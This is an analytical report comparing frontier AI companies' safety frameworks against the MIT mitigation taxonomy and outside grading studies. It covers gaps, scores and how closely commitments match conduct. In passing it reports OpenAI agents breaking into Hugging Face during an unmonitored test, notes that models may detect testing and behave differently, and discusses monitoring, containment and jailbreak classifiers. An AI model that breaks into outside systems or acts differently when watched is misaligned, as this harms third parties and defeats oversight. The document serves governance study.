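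Anthropic's external review shows the need for such a rule, because it could plausibly fit three of the four categories. The taxonomy lists independent risk assessments under risk management, third-party audits under testing and auditing, and outside assessments of a model's capabilities under third-party system access. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers receive the Risk Report and comment on its evidence, reasoning and redactions, but Anthropic doesn't have to give them the model. Testing and auditing is therefore the best fit, and the other two are secondary. The six Apollo Research staff who will work inside OpenAI belong under third-party system access, because the arrangement's value comes from their access.

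Misuse classifiers could go in either of two technical subcategories. Model safety engineering includes filtering inputs and outputs, and content safety controls include detecting prohibited content. But content safety controls are defined mainly as finding and labelling what an AI system has produced. A classifier that blocks a question about growing a pathogen acts before the model has produced anything, so model safety engineering is the better fit and content safety controls are secondary.

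The rule helps only after a coder has decided what counts as one safeguard. Anthropic described its planned defence against misuse as four layers. A coder who treats this as one safeguard would put it under model safety engineering. If the coder splits it up, the access controls go under access management, the classifiers under model safety engineering, the slower monitors under post-deployment monitoring, and the procedures for handling new jailbreaks under incident response. The defence then appears in four subcategories, so a company that describes its safeguards in more detail will appear to have more of them.

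### What the three frameworks leave empty

Six subcategories have no safeguard from the three frameworks as their best fit.

| Empty subcategory | Nearest thing in the three frameworks | Another company document that helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Conflict of interest protections | Anthropic's external reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company | No clear match |
| 1.6 Environmental impact management | None | Google's reports on its models, mostly in vague terms |
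| 1.7 Societal impact assessment | None | Anthropic's research on societal impacts |
| 2.4 Content safety controls | Misuse classifiers | Google's content safety policies |
| 3.2 Data governance | Google DeepMind's checks for tampering with training data | No clear match |
| 4.6 User rights and recourse | None | Anthropic's usage policy, in part |

Three of these are close calls. A coder who also counted secondary fits could fill 2.4 with the classifiers and 3.2 with the checks on training data, although those checks are meant to stop sabotage, not protect privacy. Conflict of interest protections are the hardest to settle because the taxonomy's definition concerns whether a company's leaders can put safety before profit, while Anthropic's rule concerns the people who review its work. With all three filled, the frameworks would cover 20 of the 23 subcategories.

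None of the frameworks' safeguards plausibly fits the other three categories, on the environment, society and users' rights, because the frameworks cover other harms. A company that has set no threshold for job losses or carbon emissions has no reason to include a safeguard against them in its framework.

Some documents help, but only partly. Anthropic says in its policy that its societal impacts research addresses concerns other than catastrophic risk. That research might show that a model was putting people out of work, but the finding wouldn't oblige Anthropic to act. Under the usage policy, people must be told when AI has contributed to certain important decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan. This gives them some of the information they would need to object, but the duty to tell them falls on Anthropic's customers.

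Behaviour specifications strengthen coverage of model alignment, which the frameworks address only thinly. In its framework, Anthropic plans regular assessments of Claude's behaviour, which fit this category because it includes systems for verifying a model's values. Training a model to follow a written constitution also belongs there, while the published constitution falls under system documentation.

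### Safeguards that the taxonomy doesn't expect

The taxonomy's one subcategory for monitoring covers systems after deployment, but the Hugging Face incident happened during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the incident, describes work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI was tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions.

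A sandbox that contains a model probably fits best under model safety engineering, which includes constraints on what a model can do. It doesn't fit easily under infrastructure security, whose purpose is to stop theft and spying. The taxonomy lists containment under incident response, but a sandbox has to work before anything goes wrong.

Anthropic has a similar goal, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state, for its own research. It wants to log all critical AI development activities and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. A coder could classify this as post-deployment monitoring only by counting use inside the company as deployment.

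One of Anthropic's planned safeguards has no place in the taxonomy. If a model could substitute for the rare experts needed to create a novel biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic would identify the most worrying ways this could happen and write recommendations to help governments detect and respond to them. Saeri and colleagues found a similar measure, testifying to policymakers about catastrophic risks, but it was one of 16 they couldn't classify. The 16 also include avoiding hype and building a safety culture. Safety culture is a serious omission, since the researchers suggest that internal conditions may explain why some organisations carry out their safeguards well and others don't.

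Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, looked for gaps in a different way, by studying how people and organisations responded after AI systems had failed. They gathered 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, extracted responses from 6,893 of them by prompting, and sorted the responses into the MIT taxonomy. Where the responses didn't fit, they added nine subcategories and four top-level categories:

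- corrective and restrictive actions, such as limiting a system's features
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial.

About 40 per cent of the labels assigned in the paper were new. The paper calls this a 67 per cent increase in coverage, but that figure compares 9,629 new labels with 14,365 old ones. The number of subcategories rose by 39 per cent, from 23 to 32.

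News stories favour visible responses, such as lawsuits, and usually don't report a classifier blocking a request, so the proportions are weak evidence of which safeguards companies use most. Denial also doesn't meet Saeri and colleagues' definition of a mitigation, because denying a failure makes it neither less likely nor less harmful. The corrective action category is more useful for understanding the frameworks. The original taxonomy covers part of this category under incident response, which includes shutting a model down or going back to an earlier version. Anthropic once promised to withdraw a model if its safeguards proved inadequate, but its current policy doesn't include that promise.

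### Having a safeguard and having a strong one

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy records whether a measure is present and doesn't evaluate how well it works, what it costs or how it interacts with others. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, the MIT database links each measure to its source and to supporting evidence. But the taxonomy's subcategories sort measures only by kind. In its guidance for AI assistants that answer questions about its data, the Initiative still calls the taxonomy preliminary and tells the assistants to distinguish a measure from evidence that it works.

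Suppose two developers each receive 100,000 requests for help with a weapon. One developer's classifier misses 1 in 1,000 and lets 100 through, while the other's misses 1 in 10 and lets 10,000 through. Both classifiers would have the same entry under model safety engineering.

The frameworks often leave this information out, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's for this. Committees also differ in their powers. The taxonomy's examples of board oversight include the power to veto a deployment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot veto one, but it goes in the same subcategory as a committee that can.

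A safeguard can also be strong but not running. Anthropic had classifiers but left them off for some conversations, and OpenAI had monitoring but wasn't using it on the model that attacked Hugging Face. Someone classifying safeguards from the companies' documents would have recorded both as present throughout.

On its policy page, Anthropic lists 17 kinds of security control that it planned for ASL-3, from hardware keys for staff who need the model's weights to searches of its offices for listening devices. It calls these "non-binding descriptions". In its current policy, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but describes the security controls only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". It could therefore stop searching its offices without breaking the policy, as long as its overall protection remained as strong.

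When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes. This commits Anthropic to being open about the safeguard but not to keeping it in place.

Anthropic is much more specific about its reporting channels for staff. Employees can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously and choose among recipients, including an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic must investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also can't use a non-disparagement agreement to stop staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI lets employees report suspected violations as well, so both companies have an entry under whistleblower protection, but the entry doesn't reflect how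 much either company offers.

Halts to development belong under safety decision frameworks in the MIT taxonomy, whatever triggers them. OpenAI's halt depends on how capable the model is, while Anthropic's promised delays also depend on what its competitors are doing.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both use safety cases. Google requires one only for a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), so it could train and release a model that stayed below every CCL without writing one. OpenAI requires one before any research job in which a model acts as an agent.

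OpenAI's practice starts earlier and applies to more models, but Google's has a firmer basis because Google wrote the requirement into its framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a framework with such a requirement.

The taxonomy lists safety cases as an example of governance disclosure, which makes sense only if a company publishes them. The table of 13 safeguards puts Google's under safety decision frameworks because only the company's own staff can read them. OpenAI's would go there too, and a reader who saw only the category would think the two companies had adopted the same practice.

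## How outside researchers grade the frameworks

Two developers can promise the same kind of safeguard, but one much more firmly than the other. Some researchers therefore grade the frameworks as well as classifying their contents. The grades are low. The best framework scored 34 per cent in a study with 65 criteria, and the leading company got a C+ in a broader index. But graders mostly judge what companies have written, and in 2026 companies sometimes did better than their written commitments and sometimes worse.

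### Sixty-five criteria from older industries

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped their criteria into four dimensions:

- **Risk identification:** how the company looks for known and unknown risks, and works out how each could lead to harm.
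- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it accepts, and what measurements would tell it that it was near the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** which safeguards it uses, and how it checks that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits the process.

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total score. Within each dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. They scored every criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider".

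In the first version of the study, total scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best practice found on each criterion would have scored 52 per cent. In a 2026 revision, scores run from 8 to 34 per cent, and the combined framework would score 54 per cent. The revision still scores Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the rewrite of February 2026.

| Developer | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
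|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
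| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The ranking depends partly on the weights. If governance made up less than about 19 per cent of the total, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic. Without governance, G42 would fall from third to fifth. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write G42's framework, so it isn't surprising that the framework does well on SaferAI's criteria.

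The low totals also reflect a demanding standard, which the researchers call aspirational. In an earlier comparison, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored company policies against 42 practices that the British government had set out for frontier AI. No company met more than 82 per cent of them, though that is still far above the later study's top score of 34 per cent. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what each study required for full marks.

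On governance, the median framework scores 20 per cent, while a framework combining the best practices would score 75. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could close much of this gap by adopting arrangements that already exist, such as board risk committees and internal audits. On analysis and evaluation, even the combined framework reaches only 39 per cent, possibly because nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the criteria.

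Smaller or less advanced developers score highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. For example, Amazon describes its security measures in the most detail, and Naver ties with OpenAI for the best oversight by a board committee. The leading developers could copy these practices, but a company whose models are well behind the frontier can promise a lot without having to act on it soon.

### Scoring one criterion

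One criterion is whether a company clearly states its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, for every risk domain in its framework. It can use the same limit for several domains, and it can describe a scenario instead of giving a number. For full marks, it would have to meet the highest standard the researchers can imagine, with no gaps.

Meta got the highest score, 75 per cent. Its 2025 framework listed catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each domain, such as widespread economic damage from scams. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent. Version 3.0 of its framework linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining these terms, and set no criteria for accepting misalignment risk.

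Meta's score looks generous, because the company lists the disasters it wants to prevent but doesn't say how large a chance of each one it would accept. On a separate criterion, for setting a tolerance that combines probability and severity, Meta scored only 10 per cent, and no company scored higher.

Stelling and colleagues give an example of a numerical tolerance: less than a 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. A 1 per cent chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $5 million a year. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $500 billion has the same expected loss, though most people would worry far more about it. A company that limited only expected loss would treat the two as equally acceptable. To distinguish them, it would need separate limits for harms of different sizes.

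One researcher drafted the scores for three of the dimensions, and another drafted those for governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. This helps make the scores consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that a different team would reach the same ones, so the single point that puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind is weak evidence that Meta's framework is better. Readers can at least check the reasoning, because the researchers published more than 100,000 words of it.

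Differences between two versions of one framework are easier to interpret. When Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to 3.0 in 2025, it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also stopped giving a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of "substantially accelerating". xAI changed many promises from "would" to "may" between its February and August 2025 versions. Both companies lost marks, though their practices may not have changed.

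### Three gaps, and whether companies closed them in 2026

None of the twelve frameworks stated a numerical risk tolerance, and the 2026 revisions don't appear to either. Google DeepMind still leaves "severe" undefined. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a scale of harm, such as more than 50 deaths, but not the probability of such an event at which OpenAI would stop. xAI refers to risk tiers that it doesn't publish. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and asking OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

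**A threshold for pausing development.** Most of the frameworks had no clear, binding promise to stop if safeguards proved inadequate. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI the highest score, 50 per cent. METR's finding that eight frameworks had conditions for halting development is more favourable, but METR recorded only whether a condition existed. It found no such condition in xAI's framework, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave xAI credit for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

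This gap has probably widened. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic is the clearest case, while Meta's inclusion is doubtful. Meta kept its halt for critical-risk models and dropped the "uniquely enable" condition, which had counted against it in the 2025 scores, so it might now score slightly higher on this criterion.

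Nine companies scored zero for searching systematically for unknown risks, and the other three scored 10 per cent. To find risks that nobody has listed, a company could let testers explore a model without telling them what to look for, then use their findings to update its threat models. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to keep searching for new categories of risk, but it dropped the promise in version 2.

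Several companies have added risks since the study. Anthropic now covers sabotage by its models, Google DeepMind has a working threshold for stealth, and Microsoft tracks loss of control and manipulation. But researchers had already discussed all of these dangers for years. Meta came closest to a real search for new risks in 2025, with regular workshops on new threats and a promise to design tests for any it found. However, one part of its process began only if a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, so it might have missed dangerous abilities that fell short of that.

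### What international standards would add

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards but does not score them. The main standards are ISO 31000, on managing risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI.

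Unlike these standards, the frameworks name the risks of frontier AI, set capability thresholds and state what should trigger a new test. Some also provide for outside testing and for reporting serious incidents, which the general standards rarely or never address. Frameworks can also change faster. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic went through nine versions of its policy in under three years.

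The frameworks often leave their basic reasoning implicit. Companies don't always define what they mean by risk or explain why they set a threshold where they did, and they seldom translate test results into the likelihood and severity of harm. If a model's score on a set of hacking puzzles rose from 70 to 80 per cent, a company following a typical framework would check whether the score had passed the threshold, whereas one following the standards would estimate how much likelier a serious attack had become and how much damage it could do.

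The standards also make senior managers accountable for managing risk and a different body accountable for overseeing how they do it, two jobs that some companies don't clearly separate. Standards require enough staff and money for the work, which most of the five frameworks leave vague or don't mention. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies also list in advance what they might do after an assessment, such as going ahead, strengthening safeguards, withholding the model or stopping development.

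Existing standards wouldn't solve the problem alone, because they are often abstract and were not written for frontier AI. A company could follow ISO 31000 carefully and still not know which test would show whether a model can help make a pathogen.

The comparison supports several of Stelling and colleagues' findings, but the two studies aren't fully independent. Several of the comparison's authors work at SaferAI, and Siméon Campos co-wrote both studies.

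### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on much more than their frameworks. Its Summer 2026 index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven experts then graded each domain from A to F, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

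| Rank | Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| 2 | OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| 4 | Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D |
| 5 | Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| 6 | Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| 7 | xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| 8 | DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D |
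| 9 | Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI fell 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Assuming all seven experts graded all six domains and each domain counted equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if about three of the 42 marks had been one step higher. xAI got an F and was 0.05 short of a D-.

Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- for safety frameworks, although neither company has published a framework. The institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. xAI, which has published a framework, scored only slightly higher, partly because it had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment.

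The companies scored lowest in existential safety, the domain that covers plans for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and every other company an F. The experts acknowledged work on monitoring and classifiers, but some objected that detecting a dangerous model does not by itself prevent the danger.

The institute is a campaigning organisation as well as a grader. Companies earn credit on one indicator for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. They earn credit on another for answering the institute's own survey. These are only two of ten indicators in one domain, so they can't explain most of the gap between Anthropic and Mistral. The institute's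 outlook is more likely to affect how low the grades are overall, since it chose the subjects and the experts. A panel less worried about extinction might have given the same companies Bs and Cs.

Both the institute and Stelling et al. rank Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second. This agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because both groups were looking for similar things. The institute's four indicators for frameworks have the same names as the study's four dimensions. One of the institute's experts, Robert Trager, also directs the Oxford initiative that led the comparison with international standards.

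### The MIRI authors' objection: too much confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against each one, then proceed as if the list were complete. They say nobody understands frontier models well enough to justify that assumption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay as its authors' own views.

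The authors show the problem by putting missing words back into the frameworks' sentences. Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", and they would add "we assess to" before "pose". The longer sentence admits that the assessment could be wrong. A company may fail to think of a dangerous ability, its tests may miss one that it did think of, or its safeguards may not work. Any one of these failures could let the danger through, and the chance of at least one is:

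chance of failure = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Here a is the chance that the company didn't anticipate the ability, b the chance that its tests miss it, and c the chance that its safeguards fail. If each were 5 per cent and independent of the others, the total would be about 14 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how three small chances can combine into a much larger one. Collman and colleagues complain that no framework calls for an estimate of the total.

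Persuasion is one of their best examples. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the risk well enough. But the same policy required a compelling case that any threat Anthropic wasn't evaluating posed no substantial risk. The researchers would accept an argument that the risk from persuasion was below a stated level, but not a lack of understanding, as a reason for leaving it out.

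The essay covers versions from December 2023 to March 2025, which the companies have since replaced, so some of its complaints are out of date. For instance, OpenAI now treats its test results as a lower limit on what an attacker could get from a model. The main complaint still applies, because the companies don't publish numerical estimates of total risk that allow for what they may have missed. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest, but they describe the risk in words such as "low".

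### Can anyone estimate the numbers?

The usual reply is that nobody can estimate these probabilities well. No one has data on AI-assisted pandemics, so Google DeepMind calls its own estimates of harm highly uncertain. Although Stelling and colleagues mark companies down for having no numerical tolerance, they concede that the methods for setting one may not exist yet.

A precise limit on risk could make a guess look like a calculation. Suppose a company decided to accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. If one expert put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, whether the project stopped or continued would depend on which expert the company believed.

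Collman and colleagues answer that companies should publish their guesses and update them. They would welcome disputes over the figures, because publication brings the assumptions into the open. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. NASA has an easier task, though, because engineers can test a valve many times, whereas an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

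The objection is much stronger against estimating a risk than against setting a limit. How much risk a company may impose on others is a question of values, which the company can answer without data on pandemics. The public could then debate whether a limit of 1 in 10,000 was too high, even if nobody could yet prove that a model stayed below it. Ziosi and colleagues take a middle position and would let companies use words or numbers if they justify the choice and explain how they deal with uncertainty.

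Companies set few numerical limits for their safeguards, and uncertainty about catastrophes doesn't explain this either, because companies can measure how well safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues suggest rules such as keeping the success rate of jailbreaks below 1 per cent, but no framework they assessed scored above 10 per cent on limits of this kind. OpenAI published Astra's refusal rate without a pass mark, and xAI dropped the pass mark it had once set for restricted questions.

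### Good grades and bad conduct, and the reverse

Stelling and colleagues take each framework at face value. They acknowledge that this could underrate a company that does more than it promises and overrate one that does less. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results.

Two developers with top scores had safety failures in 2026. Anthropic had the highest score for risk treatment, but for eleven months it left its biological weapons classifiers off for one stream of conversations. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence up to early June. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company wasn't monitoring the model they ran on.

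Companies also did things their documents didn't require. In its July index, the institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now supported the idea of a pause only if other companies stopped at the same time, and that none had promised to go first. OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks, and in November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model. The pauses were short and partial, but neither company waited for an international agreement. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, which would presumably have lowered its score.

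A few cases from one year can't show how closely grades and conduct match in general. A framework's text does sometimes affect what a developer does. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its framework. Without that threshold, OpenAI might have acted later or not at all.

The graders' recommendations may be more useful than their grades. In July the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before staff used it widely. This identified a serious weakness that a grade of C could not show. OpenAI introduced a review at that stage in November, though it may not have been following the institute's advice, since Hugging Face had given it a stronger reason.

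The wording of a framework matters most to a regulator. California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under state law, but a company can hardly break a commitment that says only that it "may" do something. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are more useful to companies developing their own methods than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. An investor or customer who wants to know whether the safeguards are in use needs evidence from inside the company, because a grade based on published text can't show this.
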